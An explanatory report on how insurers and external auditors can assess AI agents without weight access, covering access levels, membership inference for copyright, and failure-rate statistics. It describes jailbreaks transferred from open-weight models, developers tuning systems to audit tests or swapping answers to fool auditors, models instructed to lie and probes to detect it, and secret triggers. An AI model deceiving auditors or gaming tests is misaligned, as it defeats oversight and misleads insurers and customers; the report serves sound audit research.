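# Auditing AI models without access to weights or training code, and what insurers can verify

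## Auditors, insurers and levels of access to a model

An external audit of an artificial-intelligence (AI) system is an examination by a body that neither trained nor runs the system and that reports its findings to people who have to rely on it. External auditors test chatbots, hiring tools, coding assistants and AI agents, which are programs that take actions, such as changing a booking or moving money, as well as answering questions. Auditors usually work without source access, which is access to a model's weights, training code or training data. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model answers. The company that trained the model normally keeps these private, so the auditor has to draw conclusions from the model's answers.

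Insurers have begun to use such audits. A company whose AI agent deals with customers can lose money when the agent makes a mistake, and may want insurance for part of that loss. The insurer has to decide whether to accept the risk and what to charge, but it knows less about the agent than the company does, and the company knows less than the firm that trained the model.

### The parties to one policy

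Suppose a furniture retailer wants an AI agent on its website to track orders, explain the returns policy and issue small refunds. Its managers worry about mistakes, with reason. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recount how Air Canada's customer-service chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, which the airline then had to honour. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance.)

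The retailer rents its model over the internet from a developer, the company that trains the model. The retailer is the deployer, the company that uses the model in a product or service. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together hold over 80% of the market for renting models to businesses, according to the figures Trout and colleagues use. The retailer may also buy the agent half-finished from a vendor such as ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents for customer support and sales. The vendor is then another firm between the retailer and the developer.

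When the retailer applies for cover, an underwriter at the insurer decides whether to accept the risk, at what price and on what terms. The underwriter may ask for a report from an external auditor. The insurer usually passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, so that one very large loss or a run of bad years does not ruin the insurer.

Policies of this kind exist. ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its voice agents after they went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, and it gives an agent "providing incorrect information to a customer" as an example of what businesses can insure against. Its announcement doesn't report how many tests the agents failed. The tests were part of AIUC's certification scheme, and Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC meant to offer the standard, the audits and the liability cover together, so the auditor and the seller of the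 insurance can be closely tied. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have better reason than most auditors to judge a system correctly, because insurers pay when the judgement is wrong. This argument applies only to the firm that bears the loss. In new lines of business, the insurer often has a specialist firm, called a managing general agent, choose and price the risks, while the money at stake is mainly the insurer's.

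| Party | Part in the retailer's case | What it can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and rents it out | Weights, training data and internal tests; the requests that reach its servers, but little of what the retailer does with the answers |
| Deployer | The retailer | Its own instructions, documents, settings and conversation logs; of the model, only the answers |
| External auditor | Tests the agent and reports | Whatever its client can grant |
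| Insurer | Accepts and prices the risk | The application, the retailer's replies to questions, and an audit report if there is one |
| Reinsurer | Takes a share of the insurer's risk | What the insurer passes on, often for a whole class of policies at once |

### The model and the system around it

The retailer wants to insure a whole system, of which the model, the trained network, is only one part. Before a customer's question reaches the model, the retailer's software adds standing instructions, known as the system prompt (be polite, never promise a delivery date). It also finds and adds relevant documents, such as the current returns policy, a step called retrieval. The model can then use tools, small programs that check an order or issue a refund. Filters, some belonging to the retailer and others to the developer, scan both the question and the answer and can block either.

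Trout and colleagues stress that two systems that share a model can fail in very different ways, depending on their instructions, retrieval and safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several developers' models. The models were similar in age and ability, but the results varied dramatically, and the difference seems to have come largely from the safeguards. An insurer that priced those systems by the general quality of the models would have misjudged the copyright risk.

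Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only send questions and read answers cannot study a filter separately from the rest of the system. Suppose the auditor asks the retailer's agent for another customer's address, and it refuses. The refusal may come from the model's training, the system prompt or a filter, or the address tool may require a login. If the retailer then changes its filter supplier, a refusal that came from the model should continue, but one that came from the filter may not.

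The same uncertainty makes it harder to assign blame. A wrong answer about refunds can come from an out-of-date page in the retailer's files or from the model making something up. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a business may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the business misconfigured the agent.

### What each kind of access allows

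Casper and colleagues took the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing, and added the term outside-the-box for access to information about a system's development and use.

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. For the retailer's agent, the auditor could write 2,000 invented complaints and count how often the agent promises a refund that the returns policy does not allow. The auditor could also try jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round a system's safeguards. Black-box access can still go well beyond what a paying customer gets. The black-box access described in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) includes versions of the model without safety training, switches that turn the filters off, and the model's written-out reasoning.

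Grey-box access adds some internal signals, most commonly the probability that the model gave to each word it might have produced. For example, the agent might tell every test customer that returns close after 30 days, while the probabilities show that it gave "60" a one in 200 chance of appearing instead of "30". An auditor who only reads answers would probably need hundreds of repeats to see that mistake once, but an auditor with the probabilities can see from a single answer that it is possible.

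White-box access means full access to the weights and to the activations, the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. The auditor can then calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output, and use this to search automatically for a message that makes the agent pay out. The auditor can also fine-tune a copy of the model, meaning train it a little further, to find out whether the developer's safety training has removed an ability or only hidden it.

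Outside-the-box access covers documents, logs, data, internal test results and conversations with staff. An auditor could read the retailer's record of past complaints and write tests based on the problems customers had. With the developer's cooperation, the auditor could also check whether the model had seen the test questions during training, since a good score would then prove little.

Researchers define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues list it with white-box techniques. Casper and colleagues put training data under outside-the-box access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) puts it under white-box access. An underwriter who reads "white-box audit" on a certificate therefore cannot tell whether anyone looked at the training data, and has to ask for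 a list of what the auditor had. Researchers also disagree about the value of the weakest level of access. Casper and colleagues find it insufficient for a rigorous audit, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum an audit needs.

### Why the source stays closed

The retailer normally has only black-box access to the model it rents, so it cannot give an auditor access to the weights. It can show the auditor its system prompt, documents, tool settings and logs, which amounts to good outside-the-box access to its own part of the system. The insurer reads the auditor's report or the retailer's application form, which puts it two steps from the developer, with the retailer in between. If a vendor built the agent, the insurer is three steps away.

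But some developers, several of them Chinese, publish their models' weights. A retailer that runs such a model can give its auditor white-box access, though usually not the training data. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a rented model.

Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. That seems too strong for the retailer in one respect. If 2,000 test complaints produce four wrong refunds, that result is valid whatever the developer did. The audit of the model matters for failures the retailer's auditor did not think to test for, and for anything the developer changes afterwards.

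Auditors who deal directly with developers do not always get much more access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted third-party auditors. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, found that most evaluators received only black-box access, often the same public access as any user. Both can be true if few auditors count as trusted.

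Developers have reasons to limit access, some of them good. The first is to protect trade secrets. Vadlamani and colleagues note that AI companies are growing less open about their data and designs as competition increases. Even limited access can expose secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that the word probabilities a model returns can reveal its size and parts of its architecture. They add that an auditor who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

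Access also creates security risks. An auditor who has examined the filters knows how to get past them, and a version of the model without safety training would help a malicious user carry out a cyberattack. Training data can contain personal information, and Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law restricts access to some datasets, while export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain material.

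Staff time matters too, since someone has to supervise the visitors. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, 20 working days is appropriate for most external evaluations of a model. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week.

A partial remedy is for the developer to keep the only copy of the model and let auditors run their procedures on it remotely, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access. This addresses the risk of stolen weights much better than the risk of misuse, because a model without safeguards can help an attacker even if its weights stay on the developer's servers.

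### Premiums, limits and the missing loss history

The price of a policy is the premium. When something goes wrong, the policyholder makes a claim, and the insurer pays up to the policy limit, the most it has agreed to pay, usually counted over a year. The policyholder often bears the first part of each loss, the deductible. Policies cover two broad kinds of loss. If the retailer's agent wipes the order database, the retailer suffers the loss itself, which insurers call a first-party loss. If the agent gives a customer bad advice and the customer sues, the policy has to respond to a liability claim. (Existing business policies often neither include nor exclude AI, so the retailer may not know which of these it is already covered for.)

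To set a premium, an insurer starts from the expected loss, which is the number of losses it expects in a year (frequency) multiplied by the cost of each (severity). Frequency is the number of uses multiplied by the failure rate, which is the share of uses in which the system fails in a defined way.

In an invented example, the retailer's agent handles 200,000 conversations a year. In one of every 10,000 it grants a refund it should have refused, at an average cost of $500, which adds up to 20 incidents and $10,000 a year. In one of every million it gives dangerous advice about fixing a bookcase to a wall, and the resulting claim costs $2 million. This happens only about once in five years, but it adds $400,000 a year to the expected loss, forty times as much as the refunds. A policy limit of $1 million reduces the insurer's share of that to roughly $200,000 a year, and with a deductible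 of $1,000 per claim the insurer pays nothing for the refunds. The refund rate is much easier to measure by testing than the rate of dangerous advice, but it has almost no effect on the price of the insurance.

The premium has to cover the expected loss, the insurer's costs and profit, and the capital it holds against bad years. An insurer that cannot tell a careful retailer from a careless one has to charge both the same. The careful one may then decide the policy is overpriced and drop it, a problem known as adverse selection. Some insurers will prefer to refuse coverage. Pragati Awasthi of Drexel University, quoted in ITPro's *What is AI insurance?*, expects that insurers who cannot assess a risk will not cover it.

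For most risks, insurers estimate the frequency and severity of losses from their own claims records. A motor insurer has claims from many thousands of past drivers, and cars change slowly enough for last year's accidents to be a fair guide to next year's. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reports that systematic claim histories do not yet exist for AI agents, so it bases the size of losses on imagined scenarios, as insurers did in the early years of cyber, terrorism and pandemic cover. Public databases of AI incidents are little help because they rarely record what an incident cost.

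Trout and colleagues tried to build a substitute from public data. Their incident index roughly doubled each year while their usage index grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. They call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. The incident index also mixes lawsuits and press reports with measures such as the number of accounts a developer banned, which has little to do with whether a furniture shop's agent will misquote a returns policy.

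Waiting for more claims data may not solve this. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of building a product, releasing it and learning from its use takes about ten years for cars and eight months for AI agents, so a table of claims would describe systems that few people still used. It would also average over agents that have little in common besides the model they use. The researchers propose that underwriters use test results in place of claims records, with realistic test conversations to estimate how often an agent fails and deliberate attacks to estimate how bad a failure can get.

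## What can be learned by querying a model

An underwriter can use test results in place of claims records only for questions that testing can answer. The retailer's managers might tell an insurer that their agent can track an order in Spanish, that it wrongly grants a refund in one conversation out of 10,000, that it never gives out another customer's address, and that its developer did not train it on pirated books. An auditor with black-box access can check some of these statements with a single message but can learn very little about others.

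### Four kinds of claim

One transcript proves that a system can do something, such as track an order in Spanish or give a tester somebody else's address, even if it never does so again. Failing to get an address out of the agent doesn't prove that it can't give one, because an auditor who tries for a week may not have found the right message. Casper and colleagues list cases in which jailbreaks or a little further training brought back abilities that developers had tried to train away. They also point out that black-box testers need not invent every attack themselves. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed the text on an open-weight model, using its internals, and then sent it to the closed one.

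Estimating how often a model fails requires a sample of queries. If a model gets four refunds wrong in 2,000 test complaints, an auditor can estimate a failure rate of about 0.2%, with a margin of error that depends on the number of tests. But that estimate applies to complaints like the ones the auditor wrote. If the auditor writes calm, complete sentences and customers type angry fragments, the real rate could be quite different. Insurers still use this kind of evidence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, they often underwrite AI policies using simulations of how likely errors are.

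Queries can disprove a claim that a system never does something, but they cannot prove it. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10 to the power of 60 different 20-word messages, so a million tests would leave practically all of them untried. Casper and colleagues note that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. The usual assumption is that the system treats similar messages similarly. This is reasonable for ordinary customers, but much weaker for attackers, who look for exceptions, and for a model that somebody has trained to react to a secret trigger.

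Casper and colleagues see a partial way around this for auditors with white-box access. Suppose the worry is that a model tells users whatever suits their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. An auditor who sees the activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably does not represent the difference and so cannot act on it, though the classifier may also fail because it was poorly designed or trained.

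Queries give only weak evidence about why a system does something. The auditor can ask the agent why it refused a refund, but language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match the real causes. Changing one detail of the complaint at a time and observing the answer works somewhat better, though Casper and colleagues cite research in which such methods identified the wrong cause. Queries also give only weak evidence about what data the developer trained the model on, a question with particularly high financial stakes for copyright insurers.

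### The dispute over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues raise five objections to black-box audits. Cathy O'Neil, whose company carries out such audits, answers each one in *Black box auditing is fine*, a 2024 post on her blog, mathbabe. She first calls all five wrong but then grants that three are true, so most of the disagreement is about what an audit is for.

The sharpest factual dispute is over how much of a system's behavior an audit can cover. Casper and colleagues argue that a system accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it from its answers, so auditors guess which inputs matter and miss jailbreaks and other failures outside the usual test sets. O'Neil replies that she doesn't guess, because she uses all the historical data she can get and looks at how the system treated actual people. That is a strong answer for a system that has been scoring patients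 or job applicants for years. But a shopping agent that goes live next month has no such history, and the records it later builds up will contain few of the attacks it has yet to face. O'Neil's method also needs the deployer's records, which Casper and colleagues would count as outside-the-box access, so she is defending audits with more access than the ones they criticize.

They also object that black-box results can mislead. A system may pass statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the flaw. O'Neil says an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system consistently passes a whole battery of tests. In a comment under the post, she adds that any system needs constant monitoring. She doesn't address the possibility that a developer might tune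 the system to the tests.

She accepts the facts on the other three points. Black-box access does prevent an auditor from studying a filter separately from the model, but in her view an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and the people who fix it should find out where. Black-box explanations are unreliable, but she says nearly all explanations of algorithms are, so auditors should test for harm to people instead. Black-box findings also give little help with repairs, but an auditor who sells repairs has a conflict of interest.

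O'Neil makes a good case for claims about how often a system harms the people it deals with. Casper and colleagues are mostly concerned with claims that a system will never do something, and with why it fails. An insurer needs both kinds of information. A large sample of realistic complaints is enough to measure the retailer's mistaken refunds, which happen in one in 10,000 conversations. But ordinary sampling will probably miss dangerous advice about fixing a bookcase to a wall, which appears in one in a million, so the auditor needs the stronger search methods that white-box access allows.

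Insurers may also care about explanations more than O'Neil does. According to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, some AI policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Read literally, such an exclusion would apply to most businesses that rent a language model.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

Researchers can partly measure whether an auditor needs to see inside a model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated auditors with different resources and compared how well they did. Each simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor is allowed to see and outputs a verdict.

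The researchers varied access, data and compute together. At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's output. The next level adds the raw score or word probabilities behind that output, and further levels add the model's hidden layers, the successive stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries and compute by the number of parameters, or weights, in the probe. For every combination of the three, they trained a probe 64 times with different random starting points and data. They then drew contour lines through combinations that performed equally well. If a line joins deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor can substitute more queries for deeper access, or the reverse.

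| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | Does this answer belong to a different input? | Is this reply a lie? |
| Models examined | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
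| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

The fairness experiment used yes/no classifiers, which might, for example, sort loan applications. The researchers trained some to treat two groups alike and others to treat them differently. More queries cut the average error of the estimated gap between groups, which can range from 0 to 1, by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut the error by 0.02 to 0.10, and access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the predictions alone gave an accurate estimate. This makes sense because a fairness gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. The result also supports O'Neil, much of whose work is of this type.

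The second experiment tested the kind of cheating that Casper and colleagues worry about, in which a dishonest developer receives the auditor's query and returns the model's answer to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, the researchers used the nearest input on which the classifier would make the opposite decision with about the same confidence. They scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen swapped answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.00.

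When the probe saw only the yes or no, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. A "yes" looks the same for every applicant. To notice that it is wrong for a particular applicant, the auditor would have to know what the model would have said, which amounts to having a copy of the model. Adding the raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The average probe with full access therefore reached only about 0.69, although the best ones did better. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped.

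A clean audit of a yes/no system, such as a hiring filter, therefore gives an insurer little protection against a developer who supplied false answers, however many answers the auditor collected. The problem may be less severe for the retailer's agent, because a chatbot's replies contain more information than a yes or no, and a reply to the wrong question would often look out of place.

For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues switched to real language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Users asked the models whether a statement was true, and the system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe received the question and the reply, but not the system prompt.

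Most of the benefit of access came from the hidden layer nearest the output. It raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Extra queries did not fully make up for the lack of that layer. The probe reached 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. From the text alone, the AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, though on Mistral more data could replace the missing layers.

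The researchers also tried the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows the answer when a user has announced a harmful purpose. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which the model picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance. More training data often made this worse. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise the effect of a system prompt that orders the model to lie. A retailer's agent that misleads a customer about a delivery date has usually had no such order, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well a lie detector would work in an insured business, though it may still be too high.

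These results have limits. The fairness and swapped-answer experiments use tiny classifiers with five input values each, trained on synthetic data. The lie experiment uses much larger models but only one audit task, on a benchmark. The contour maps show the best of the 64 runs, chosen using the test data, which makes the probes look better than they are. A more sophisticated kind of probe might outperform them all. The study did not test access beyond hidden layers, so it does not measure what an auditor gains from fine-tuning or training data.

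Despite these limits, Goyal and colleagues want audit rules to specify access, queries and computing power together for each task. To measure its refund errors, the retailer would do better to pay for more test conversations than to argue with the developer over access to hidden layers.

### Whether a work was in the training data

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book would like to check by querying the model, and so would the developer's insurer. The standard tool is membership inference, a test that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training set. A model usually assigns slightly higher probabilities to the words of a text it was trained on than to those of other texts. Most membership inference tests measure these probabilities, so they need grey-box access.

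Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that membership inference tests cannot prove a commercial model was trained on a particular work. A novelist who accuses a developer of using her book would have to show that her test rarely gives a positive result for a model that wasn't trained on it. To do that, she would need to know how the same model would have behaved without her book. She cannot train that model because she doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and it would cost too much anyway.

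Counting false alarms on books the developer cannot have used, such as those published later, is unreliable because later books differ in subject and style, so a model may assign them lower probability for reasons other than their absence from the training data. Comparing the published book with unpublished drafts has a different flaw, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random and could just as well have called him Leo Osborne. If a developer removed every line of the novels from the training data, the model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because the data would still include reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles. The test would then wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the novels.

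Zhang and colleagues accept three forms of proof that a model was trained on a text. The first is a canary, a random string that the author hides in the text. Suppose a newspaper puts a random nine-digit number in each article, and the model later ranks one article's number among the 1,000 most probable of the billion possibilities. If the model never saw the article, the chance of this is at most 1,000 in a billion, or one in a million. In general, if a canary is drawn at random from N equally likely strings, the chance that such a model ranks it in the top k is at most k/N. The second is a watermark, a secret statistical pattern in the text's choice of words. Canaries and watermarks must be added before publication, so they can't help with books already in print. The third is extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. This is very unlikely to happen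 by chance.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) examines how weak membership inference is when the missing comparison, a model trained without the documents in question, is available. The researchers formed 7,814 pairs of similar documents and re-ran a stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with one document from each pair added by coin flip. The institute's released run was identical except that it lacked these additions, so it showed how the model would have turned out without them.

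Even with this ideal comparison, a test that wrongly flagged 1% of unused documents caught only 3.8% of documents that the model had seen once. If a developer had used 1,000 books out of 10,000, the test would flag 38 of them at those rates, along with 90 books the developer had never used. A refined score with a separate threshold for each source raised the detection rate to 31.4%, but an outsider normally has no such comparison model, and tests without one had an AUROC within 0.07 of chance. The Harry Potter problem also appeared. The model became more familiar with scientific papers that the researchers had left out, and this shift was larger than the extra familiarity from including a paper.

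Training is easier to detect for a collection of works than for a single one. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that training had taken place, at a 5% risk of a false alarm. Repetition also helps, and the test detected most papers once they had appeared in training between four and eight times. The researchers tested only one stage of training in a small model, so the figures may not hold for larger models. A publisher with many titles might make a decent statistical case against a developer whose method is public, provided it has similar unused works to compare, but it would still lack the reference for a closed model.

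A developer can also weaken the evidence on purpose. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on AI-generated paraphrases that kept the meaning of the original texts. Membership tests became much less accurate, although the models kept the knowledge in the texts. Some signal remained in some set-ups, but the researchers conclude that such tests are insufficient on their own.

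### What this means for copyright cover

The large copyright case against Anthropic depended on evidence that querying a model could not have produced. Ertan and colleagues note that the court's 2025 ruling, which held that training on the books was lawful, relied on documents and the company's admissions. The $1.5 billion settlement that followed concerned pirated copies. Anthropic handed over about 7 million downloaded files, and the plaintiffs' lawyers compiled the list of works from them, according to Anthropic Copyright Settlement's *Search Tips for Works List Lookup*. The U.S. District Court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) defines the class by those downloads. Lieff Cabraser, which represented the plaintiffs, adds in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic certified it had not used the files in any commercial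 model. If so, even a perfect test of whether a work was in Claude's training data could not have revealed the copying that led to the settlement.

Extracting memorised text from a model did matter in a German case, in which the music-rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that a Munich court held in November 2025 that lyrics memorised in a model count as a reproduction under copyright law. Simple prompts, such as a request for the words of a named song, produced the lyrics, and Conventus Law notes that the court thought the texts too long and complex for coincidence. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the court did not have to infer it. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending on appeal.

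For an insurer, copyright risk therefore has two parts. The first is that the system's output copies a protected work, for example when the retailer's agent writes a product description. An auditor can test for this by prompting the system with known works and counting close copies, although a clean result covers only the works and prompts tried. The second is that the developer obtained or used works unlawfully. An insurer can learn very little about this by testing the model, so it has to rely on purchase records, download logs and the developer's own statements. For the same reason, if a policy excludes losses from training on unlicensed works, the insurer will struggle to show with a membership test that the exclusion applies to a claim.

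Insurance against copyright claims is easier to find for AI outputs. The Lloyd's coverholder Testudo planned a policy for copyright infringement caused by AI outputs, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Older policies are less dependable. Cyber policies often include a limited amount for copyright claims, but Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (2026) describes new endorsements that exclude claims from "automated content creation". However, some professional liability policies have no copyright exclusion, and Haynes Boone cites a February 2026 ruling in Massachusetts that an insurer had to defend copyright claims under such a policy.

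A French bill could make weak evidence much more costly to developers and their insurers. Next's *Entrainement des IA et droit d'auteur* reports that the Senate voted unanimously for the bill on April 8, 2026. Under it, a court would presume that a developer had used a work once a piece of evidence made this plausible, and the developer would have to prove that it had not. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, objects that proving a work's absence from billions of words would mean exposing trade secrets. The National Assembly ran out of time to debate the bill on November 19, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*. If the bill passes, a claimant might be able to start a case with a membership test that could never prove the developer used the work.

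## How many tests it takes to bound a failure rate

An auditor can use queries to find out how often the retailer's agent grants a refund it should have refused, but not to settle whether a developer trained on a particular book. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed.

### When every test is clean

Suppose the agent grants a wrong refund in a share p of its conversations, and the auditor's tests are independent. The chance that one test comes out clean is 1 − p, and the chance that all n do is (1 − p)^n. If the agent fails in 1% of conversations, the chance of 300 clean tests is 0.99^300, just under 5%. An auditor who sees 300 clean tests can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

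Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the general formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the highest failure rate still consistent with n clean tests at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for more than about 30 tests the result is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is therefore about 0.1%. At that rate, a chain of shops whose agent handles 2 million conversations a year could face 2,000 wrong refunds, and the retailer with 200,000 conversations could face 200, though the true number may be zero. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the auditor needs about 3 million tests without a failure. The number of tests needed doesn't depend on how many conversations the agent handles, so a small shop has to run as many as a large chain to show the same rate.

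The bound also depends on the confidence level. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a million tests on some combinations of model and task without a failure. They report an upper bound of 5.3 failures in a million because they used a 99% interval, while the rule of three gives 3 in a million for the same run. An underwriter comparing two audits has to check that both used the same confidence level.

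The chance that a particular agent's failure rate is below a 95% bound depends on what the underwriter believed before testing, so it may not be 95%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a run without failures should shift that belief, using 520 tests, the size of a public set of harmful requests called AdvBench. If the underwriter is unsure whether an agent fails 1% or 0.5% of the time, passing all 520 tests multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies the odds by only 1.3, because an agent that fails 0.1% of the time still has a 59% chance of passing every test.

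Kaur assumes that nobody could feasibly run more than 100,000 tests. He concludes that if two possible failure rates are both below about one in 70,000, passing every test can't even double the odds in favor of the lower one. But if a test conversation costs two cents, 3 million of them cost $60,000, which a large insurer might consider paying. Writing 3 million conversations that differ from one another and grading them all correctly would be much harder.

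### When some tests fail

If the auditor sees failures, the bound is the failure rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson method. For rare failures, it amounts to replacing the 3 in 3/n with 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two, 9.2 after four and 17 after ten.

Four wrong refunds in 2,000 test complaints therefore give an upper bound of 9.2/2,000, or 0.46%, more than twice the estimated rate of 0.2%. For the retailer, the estimate is 400 wrong refunds a year and the upper bound is about 920. To narrow the gap, the auditor needs to observe more failures, which takes many tests when failures are rare. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million tests.

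Comparing two agents' failure rates takes more tests than bounding one agent's. Kaur estimates that detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, with an 80% chance of success, takes about 3,700 tests on each agent. Bounding a single agent's rate below 1% takes only 299. An insurer that wants to charge careful retailers less than careless ones may need over ten times as many tests per retailer as one that only wants to turn away the worst.

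The arithmetic also assumes that the auditor chose the tests in advance and reports all of them. Suppose the agent fails four tests, the retailer rewrites the instructions that caused the failures, and the auditor reruns the same 2,000 tests. A clean second run mainly shows that the retailer fixed those four faults. Kaur recommends that auditors register their tests and pass marks beforehand, and that independent bodies keep the test questions private.

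### Tests that repeat one another

Few auditors write 3,000 separate complaints, because it is quicker to write 100 templates ("My [item] arrived [number] days late and I want my money back") and fill in each one 30 ways. If the agent handles one version of a template correctly, it will probably handle the other 29 too, so those 29 tests add little evidence.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula as 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the number of tests in each group and ρ is the intra-class correlation, the share of variation in results that comes from differences between groups. With 30 variants and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 29, or 15.5. Dividing 3,000 tests by 15.5 leaves about 190 effective tests. The rule of three gives a bound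 of roughly 1.5%, fifteen times the original. At that rate, the chain with 2 million conversations could face about 30,000 wrong refunds.

Kaur warns that this shortcut is rough and recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate. For the same 100 templates, the model gives a bound of about 0.75%, half the shortcut's bound but still more than seven times the naive one. If the variants of a template always passed or failed together, the auditor would effectively have only 100 tests and a bound of 3%. An auditor who sees no failures can't measure how they cluster, so the correlation has to come from earlier runs or a cautious guess.

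When tests turn up failures, researchers can correct for clustering with standard tools. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts clustered standard errors from the social sciences, which widen the margin of error according to how closely the results within a group agree. But developers often don't publish enough data for outsiders to make this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 harmful prompts produced a bad answer. Anthropic drew five answers per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad. A reader can work out the share of prompts that can produce a bad answer, but not the share of answers that are bad, which is the rate that affects users.

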